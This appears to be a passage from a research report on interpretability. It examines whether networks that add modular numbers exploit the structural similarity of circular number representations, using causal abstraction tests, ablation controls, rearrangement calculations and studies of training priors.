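This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which treats both the algorithm and the network as systems of variables in which some values determine others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if we can map the network's states to the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions have matching results. Take an algorithm for addition modulo 5 that first computes the sum and then prints it. If we run it on 3 + 4 but set the sum to the value from 1 + 2, it prints 3 instead of 2. The network should also output 3 when we run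 it on 3 + 4 but replace the state that corresponds to the sum with the one from 1 + 2.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect such tests to what an internal state represents. They adopt three conditions for a state to represent a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A state for the sum in our network could meet all three. It varies with a + b and determines the answer. If we swap in the state for 3 while the network computes 3 + 4, the state misrepresents the sum and the network gives a wrong answer.

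This supports the claim that the state represents a sum, at least if content depends on causal role, but not the claim that structural similarity is responsible. A network could pass the same interchange test by storing each possible sum as an arbitrary vector, looking up the vector for each pair of inputs and attaching an answer to it. The test only swaps in states that the network normally produces, so it never changes how the numbers are arranged. In Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's terms, the intervention is cleaner than deletion but leaves the degree of similarity unchanged.

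The test may also leave open other questions about content. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, distinguish finding and manipulating a representation from saying what it represents. A language model's period-10 circle is a modest example, since we can steer it without knowing whether it groups numbers or the last digits of numerals. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions does not, without further conditions, establish where the network represents each variable.

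The mapping itself causes a more serious problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reversible mapping of unlimited complexity can align any network with any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task and that each layer's state preserves enough information to identify the input. In experiments with a flexible non-linear mapping, even language models with random weights, which could not do the task, passed 100 per cent of interchange tests for an algorithm that chooses between two names. With linear mappings, only the fully trained model came close to that score.

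Their theorem raises an old problem with structural similarity. Five coins mirror addition modulo 5 if we may choose any relation among them. Similarly, a network implements any algorithm if we may choose any mapping from its states. In both cases, the match can come from our choice of relation or mapping.

Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived mapping can give an experimenter control over the network, and they are willing to call this implementation. But they deny that every such mapping explains the network well. A good explanation should predict what the network does with inputs that weren't used to construct the mapping. Sutter and colleagues also note that their theorem does not guarantee this kind of generalisation. The helix does fairly well by this standard, since it has a short, fixed formula and predicted usable states for numbers left out of the fit.

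### Controls for an ablation of a number circle

Deleting a circle can still be useful evidence if the experimenter tests the main rival explanations. The most basic comparison deletes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions and the same amount of variation among the number states. If performance falls just as far, the network may simply be sensitive to any disturbance of that size. Matching only the number of dimensions would be too easy a test in a large model such as GPT-J. In a small network, a few circles may account for nearly all the variation, so a full match may be impossible. The experimenter can then compare partial deletions of equal size.

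An unrelated task tests whether the deletion has harmed something more general than addition. A language model needs at least two such tasks. A grammar question with no numbers would reveal general damage, and copying a number would show whether the model can still tell numbers apart. If addition fails but copying survives, the failure is less likely to come from confusing the numbers. Comparing against a random subspace cannot replace these tests, because a component can matter more than random ones and still matter for other tasks, as Li and Subramani found. A network trained only on modular addition has no unrelated task, so the researchers would have to train it on a second task from the start.

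Graded removal, in which the experimenter shrinks a circle's radius in steps and records the logits, helps to rule out a sudden breakdown caused by unnatural states. In the idealised five-circle network, shrinking the circle for frequency 52 reduces the correct answer's lead linearly. If a real network changes little until the circle is nearly gone and then fails abruptly, unfamiliar states or an exhausted backup would better explain the failure. But a steady decline does not show that success depends on the degree of similarity, because shrinking a circle gradually reduces the distances between numbers while leaving every angle unchanged until the radius reaches zero.

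An experimenter can use the pattern of errors to distinguish the loss of a particular circle from added noise. In the same idealised network, the distance between the right answer and its closest rival depends on which frequency is missing. There is no reason to expect general damage to produce the distances that the formula predicts, or to make them change with the deleted frequency. The experimenter can check these distances even when the network still answers correctly, by finding the wrong answer with the highest logit.

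## Experiments that change how the structure matches the task

Deleting or shrinking a number circle does not change the order of the numbers around it. A more precise test would keep the circle intact and change how that order matches arithmetic. A small example shows what to expect from such a test and why its simplest version is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Rearranging five numbers

The example is this report's own calculation, not a published experiment. An idealised network adds modulo 5. The numbers 0 to 4 sit at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The network adds the angles of a and b, and the readout gives the number that belongs at the resulting angle. We then rearrange the points in one of three ways:

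- Swap the points for 1 and 2.
- Turn every point one step, so that 0 moves to 72 degrees, 1 to 144 and so on.
- Double every number, so that each number a moves to where 2a used to be. This puts 1 at 144 degrees, 2 at 288, 3 at 72 and 4 at 216.

We can leave the readout unchanged or relabel it in the same way, so that it gives the answer 1 at whatever angle the number 1 now has. The last column allows any relabelling of the five angles.

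| Change | Distances kept, of 10 | Correct sums, readout fixed | Correct sums, readout relabelled by the same change | Correct sums, best relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Turn one step | 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Double | 0 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Doubling the angles changes the distance between every pair of numbers but preserves addition. For 1 + 2, the angles 144 and 288 add up to 72 degrees after subtracting a full turn. The old readout gives 1, while the relabelled readout gives 3 because 3 now sits at 72 degrees. With the old readout, the network is right only when a + b is 0, which gives 5 correct sums, as many as guessing would give on average.

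The turn keeps every distance the same, but the old readout gets every sum wrong because each of the two inputs adds an extra step. Relabelling the readout by one step removes only half of the error, so it takes a relabelling of two steps to remove all of it.

When we relabel the readout by the same change, the network gets a sum right exactly when the angles of a and b add up to the angle of a + b. The number of correct sums therefore equals the number that the circle preserves, and distance has no effect. This result follows from the design of the idealised network, but it is the pattern to look for in a trained one.

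With a fixed readout, success depends instead on how well the circle matches the readout. Of the 120 ways to place five numbers on the five points, four preserve addition, but only the original placement gives the correct answer for every sum.

### Does success change only when similarity does?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski claim that changing a vehicle's structure changes success only insofar as it changes the vehicle's similarity to the target. Doubling with a fixed readout looks like a counterexample, because the circle is as structurally similar to addition as before, but the number of correct sums falls from 25 to 5.

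They could reply that similarity always holds under some mapping from internal states to numbers, and that the readout determines which mapping counts. The readout maps the point at 144 degrees to 2. After doubling, an input of 1 activates that point, so under that mapping the network represents 1 as 2. Similarity would then have fallen along with success.

The reply saves the claim, but the same reasoning would also apply to thermostats. The relations among the five points have not changed. Only which number activates which point has changed, and a detector's success depends on that kind of matching too. A thermostat would also fail if its strip took its 17-degree shape at 33 °C. If this sort of mismatch counts as a loss of structural similarity, the thermostat's failure would count as evidence that thermostats exploit similarity, which Gładziejewski and Miłkowski deny.

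The claim is plausible if it is restricted to experiments that correct the readout for each arrangement in the same way. Success at adding depends on whether the relations among the states match addition and whether the readout decodes each state correctly. A street map with the right layout but the wrong street names has only the second problem. Once the experimenter has corrected the readout, any remaining failures come from the relations.

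The turned circle preserves addition only under the relation "add the angles, then go back one step", and a readout relabelled by two steps works with that relation. The degree of similarity therefore depends on both the circle and the later processing, because the later processing determines which relation we should measure.

A network can have a good circle without equally good later processing. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, some networks had memorised their training sums without yet generalising, but idealised networks built from the phases of their waves already reached substantial accuracy.

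### Why shuffling the embedding is not enough

In a small network that receives numbers only through its embedding table, shuffling the table's rows after training is equivalent to swapping the inputs. For example, giving 1 the vector for 2 has the same effect as entering 2 instead of 1. The result depends only on which answers the network gives to which inputs, so it is not evidence of how the network computes them.

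A memorised list would therefore match the angle-adding network after a turn, a doubling or a swap, whether the readout is fixed or relabelled by the same change. The same holds for larger networks. In any network that adds perfectly modulo 113, swapping two numbers leaves 12,323 of the 12,769 sums correct (96.5 per cent), and doubling every number leaves 113 correct. These figures can be calculated without examining the network's internals.

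A more informative experiment moves the points to places that no number normally occupies. Suppose we turn the points for a and b forward by two fifths of a step each, so that each is still closest to its own number. A network that identifies the two numbers and then looks up their sum would give the same answer as before. A network that adds angles would land four fifths of a step further on, so its answer would usually rise by one.

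In a network with several circles, the experimenter would turn each circle in proportion to its frequency. The prediction is the same for the Clock and the Pizza, so the experiment tests their shared claim that the positions of both points jointly determine the answer.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on a network trained on modular addition. The closest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim moved the model's state for a day of the week a short way around its circle and found that the output hardly changed. We would expect this if the model identifies the day before doing anything else with it. A small network that adds with a number circle might behave quite differently.

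### The reordering test on two networks

The thermostat with the reordered strip still works because each shape keeps the right effect on the furnace. We can run the same test on two networks that add modulo 5.

One is a network of 25 detector units, one for each pair of inputs, and each unit raises the score of a single answer. Suppose we change the internal state for 3 so that it resembles the state for 0 more than the state for 4, then adjust the units that respond to 3 to recognize its new state. The network still gets all 25 sums right. We could rearrange the states in any way and repair the network one unit at a time, and no repair would depend on the states for the other numbers.

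The other network adds angles. We may relabel its readout but must leave the adding step unchanged. Under this constraint, only 20 of the 120 arrangements allow the network to get all 25 sums right. Each of the other 100 allows at most 13, because sums with different answers end at the same angle.

The test could be called unfair because it lets us adjust the step that combines the inputs in the detector network but not in the adding network. This objection has some force, since if we could rebuild the adding step too, we could make it move every point back to its old place before adding. But that repair would restore the old arrangement of the angles inside the network, as we would expect if the arrangement matters, while repairing the detector network doesn't restore any such arrangement.

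The test is harder to apply to a trained network, because nobody knows in advance which parts combine the inputs and which only read the result. For example, a memorising network might send all pairs with the same sum to one shared state. Relabelling its readout would then be no more useful than in the angle-adding network. The reordering test defines exploitation well, but rotating points by a fraction of a step would be a better experiment.

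### Right shape, wrong orientation

Language models provide a real case in which states keep their relations but stop working. Juan and colleagues compared how Gemma4-12B-it handled addition and subtraction problems given as text and the same problems given as images. For each format and operation, they used training to find 22 directions in the model's state along which swapping the contents swapped the answer. They then tested whether the directions found for one format worked for the other.

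The scores below are for the same operation in the two formats. A score of 0 means the directions work no better than random ones, and 100 means they work as well as the receiving format's own directions.

| What the researchers carried over | Score |
|---|---|
| The same directions | 53.2 |
| Changes between numbers, after a fitted rotation | 71.8 |
| The same changes, after a fitted rotation and one change of scale | 91.4 |
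| The same changes, after any fitted linear map | 96.3 |
| The same changes, rescaled but not rotated | 0.6 |

A "change between numbers" here is the difference between two states, such as the one that turns the answer 52 into 71. A random rotation failed, with or without rescaling. Any rotation, random or fitted, preserves the distances and angles among these changes, so the random one kept their arrangement but pointed them in the wrong directions for the model's later layers, much like the turned circle with its old readout.

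The success of the fitted rotation suggests that the model arranges numbers in the same way for text and images. Juan and colleagues used one rotation for all the numbers and tested it on problems that they had not used to fit it. Two sets of arbitrary labels would not usually line up like this. The failure of the random rotation does not show that relations matter, since arbitrary labels would fail too. The experiment also leaves open whether the model succeeds because the shared arrangement matches arithmetic, since it compares two internal structures with each other and not with addition.

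Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, kept the circular structure but changed the operation, using tasks such as naming the day two days after Monday or the month before June. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seven of the nine task types had both a circular arrangement and a small set of neurons in one layer that sufficed for the task, though only three of the seven sets still sufficed on new prompts. While the model worked on one task, Desai and Pendharkar silenced the neurons selected for another, then replaced their activity with activity recorded during that other task.

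The recorded activity came either from a question with the same shift, such as two steps forward, or from one with a different shift. Activity from the same shift restored 0.651 more of the right answer's lead than activity from a different shift, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Both kinds came from tasks with circular arrangements, so the circular arrangement alone does not explain the difference.

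The contrast is imprecise because Desai and Pendharkar took the different shift from a fixed list that began with two steps back. A question that moved forward was therefore usually paired with activity for moving backward, and the model may have responded only to the direction. The neurons could also encode the position of the answer rather than the movement towards it. A finer measure of how similar two tasks' operations were was almost uncorrelated with how well the transplant worked (ρ = 0.031, where 1 is perfect agreement in rank). The causal-relevance criterion requires an effect that varies by degrees, but this experiment showed only a difference between a match and a mismatch. However, the experiment compared tasks with one another, not with arithmetic, and errors in the measure could have hidden a real trend.

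### Training networks towards the wrong structure

Experiments can also change the match by influencing which structure a network learns. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 97, with an extra penalty. The penalty acted on the internal state at the equals sign, which the network uses to produce its answer. It pulled together the states of problems in the same group and pushed apart those of problems in different groups.

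The groups could reflect the true structure, with 9 + 5 and 7 + 7 together because both make 14. They could also reflect a related but wrong structure, with 9 + 5 and 7 + 3 together because subtracting the second number from the first gives 4 in both, or be random groups of the same sizes. A companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), added two more kinds of group. A run counted as generalising if it reached 95 per cent accuracy on unseen sums within 50,000 epochs.

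| Groups | Runs that generalised | Typical time compared with plain training |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 10 of 10 | – |
| Same a + b | 22 of 30 | Shorter with the strongest penalty, longer with weaker ones |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 | About a quarter longer |
| Random | 0 of 20 | – |
| Similar size, in bands of ten | 1 of 15 | – |
| Same two numbers in either order | 15 of 15 | Less than half |

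In the first paper, only the true structure sped up learning in the typical run. The fastest run took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for plain training from the same starting weights. Some, but not most, runs with the a − b groups also beat plain training.

It seems odd that a wrong structure should do so well. Howe's explanation is that a − b requires the same waves as a + b:

cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) + sin(wa) sin(wb)

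The formula for cos(w(a − b)) differs from the one for cos(w(a + b)) only in one sign. A network that learns to group problems by their difference must therefore build the circles that addition needs. Its 128-dimensional state has room for both the sum and the difference, so it can combine the circles in both ways. The random groups have no such pattern, and a network can learn them only by memorising.

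The bands of ten tested whether any learnable structure would help. They grouped 12 + 34 with 18 + 31, because the first numbers are both in the tens and the second numbers are both in the thirties. This grouping is orderly and easy to learn, but sharp bands are hard to build from a few waves, and the networks did about as badly as with random groups. Since the bands reflect nearness in size, a penalty that favours a real feature of numbers can still prevent a network from learning to add.

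Subtracting is turning backwards around a number circle, so a circle that preserves addition also preserves subtraction. The a − b groups were therefore not the wrong structure for a number circle. The experiment varied whether the penalty favoured number circles, and success followed that quite closely. It did not produce circles that matched addition better or worse.

The results also don't show that more similarity brings more success. Plain training succeeded in every run, whereas adding the true groups led to eight failures. Howe attributes the failures to a side effect of the penalty, which made the weights two to three times larger. When Howe limited the size of the weights, all ten runs succeeded, at a median of 8.6 times the speed of plain training. But in the companion paper, plain training with weights of the best size was just as fast, so most of the speedup came from controlling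 the size of the weights.

Weight size does not explain the main contrast. When Howe forced the weight sizes from runs with the true groups on plain training, none of the 15 runs generalised. Networks with the a − b groups learned to add even though their weights had grown about as large.

The larger problem is that a penalty during training changes the whole network. The criterion is about whether a working network would do worse if its states matched arithmetic less well, but Howe's networks with random groups never worked. Their failure shows that some structures help or hinder learning, but a finished network need not exploit a structure that helped it learn.

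Howe also reports that signs of structure came before generalisation in every run that generalised, but this order is weak evidence. In Sivasankar (2026), *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, memorisation also came before generalisation in all 179 runs that generalised, usually by a wider margin than the signs of structure did. An earlier version of that paper, which Howe cites, described such structure as a cause of generalisation. Sivasankar withdrew the claim because the intervention used to support it had never changed the structure.

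### Arithmetic cannot be rebuilt like a maze

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that a rat's success in a maze depends on the similarity between its internal map and the maze, not on the map alone. Their argument relies on rebuilding the maze to fit the rat's altered map. Arithmetic can't be changed to fit an altered network, so the network's internal structure predicts success as well as its similarity to arithmetic does.

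An experimenter can still change the task. In the modulus-5 example, we could mark answers as if 1 meant two and 2 meant one, so that 1 + 1 is 4. The network with swapped points and a relabelled readout would then get all 25 answers right and the original network would get 12, the reverse of their scores on ordinary addition. But memorised lists of the networks' answers would score the same, so this change of task cannot show that the match is structural.

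Tasks with a different structure are more useful. Multiplication modulo 5 uses the same symbols as addition but relates them differently. We can write every number except 0 as a power of 2: 1 is 2⁰, 2 is 2¹, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³. Multiplying means adding the exponents, so a circle for multiplication would place the numbers in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. For example, 2 and 4 have exponents 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so 2 × 4 is 2³, or 3.

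Sivasankar found that trained networks follow the order of exponents. For each neuron in one layer of a network trained on multiplication, Sivasankar averaged its activity over all problems with the same answer. Sivasankar then listed these averages in the order of exponents, in ordinary number order and in random orders, and measured how many neurons shared the same strongest wave in each. In all 60 networks, the measure reached a fixed threshold first in the order of exponents. Untrained networks already scored higher in that order, but after correcting for this, it still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each of three moduli.

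The internal structure therefore changes with the task, as expected if networks learn structures they can exploit. To complete the test, researchers would have to freeze the circle from a network trained on addition and train the rest of the network on multiplication, then do the reverse. If the match between structure and task matters, each task should be easier to learn with the circle from a network trained on that task. Networks with arbitrary vectors for the numbers would provide a baseline.

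But networks don't always acquire a structure that suits the task. Fu and colleagues found that networks trained to add in base 10 or 15 developed usable circles, but those trained in base 16 did not. They suggest that this is because 10 and 15 each split into smaller factors with no common divisor greater than 1, such as 3 and 5 for 15, and 16 does not.

Sometimes a task is consistent with more than one structure. In another of their experiments, every number was a single token and no sum exceeded 999. Such examples fit ordinary addition, addition modulo 1000 and addition modulo 1111 equally well, because no sum is large enough to wrap around. What the networks learned varied with their random starting weights and training method. To measure how well a network's states match the structure of its task, we have to choose one of these structures, and the network's success on those sums gives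 us no reason to prefer any of them.

### Text statistics as a rival target

A language model's internal structure might match the statistics of text rather than arithmetic, and those statistics can vary even though arithmetic cannot. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone writes about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about the likely next word. If the model's task is to predict text, it still succeeds, and the relevant match is between its structure and text.

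The sum 17 + 25 cannot change in this way, but the way people write numbers can. If everyone swapped the numerals 6 and 9, arithmetic would stay the same but the text would change. A model left unchanged would keep writing sums in the old notation and fail both at predicting text and at giving correct answers. This case does not separate the two targets, because the swap also changes what the written sums mean.

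There is good evidence that learning from text alone can produce circular representations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada and colleagues observe that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. After adjusting for how common each word is, January and March occur together about as often as June and August. They prove that, given this pattern, simple models that learn only from co-occurrences will place the months on a circle.

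Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from their statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" tends to occur near the winter months and "beach" near the summer ones. The circle can therefore form without anyone adding months, and Llama doesn't use it when it does add them, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

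The theory applies less directly to numbers. Karkada and colleagues mention number lines, but they test months, years and places. If the only pattern in text were that numbers occur together less often the further apart they are, the theory would predict strong slow waves and weaker fast ones, with no special role for period 10. For the theory to predict a distinct period-10 wave, text would also have to contain some pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

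Fu and colleagues exchanged the numbers in one passage for those in another, which broke the link between numbers and the surrounding words. Their classifier's score for recovering a number's last digit fell from 85 out of 100 to 29. When they let the model see only one number at a time, the score was 45. That model could not have seen two numbers being added, so it must have learned its partly usable period-10 structure from the words around each number.

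These results explain where a circle can come from, but they do not show what it is useful for. A model might acquire its circles by predicting text and later exploit their match with addition. Karkada and colleagues say that models exploit this kind of geometry in their computations, although their experiments concern how it arises.

To decide whether the match with text or the match with addition better explains the model's success, researchers would need to adjust each match separately, as Williams proposes for cities. They would need relations on which text and arithmetic disagree. For instance, 24 and 7 occur together unusually often in English because of the phrase "24/7", but have no special relation in addition. Researchers could first move the states for such pairs closer together or further apart in directions that leave the angles on the number circles unchanged. They could then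 turn the circles slightly while leaving those other directions alone. If the model's sums got worse only in the second case, the match with addition would be the better explanation.

Small networks trained on modular addition mostly avoid this difficulty. Their only training data is a table of sums, so the statistics of the data and the structure of addition are the same thing. This makes them better than language models for testing whether a network exploits its number circle at all, but experiments on them can't show whether a language model's circles reflect numbers or the ways people write them.
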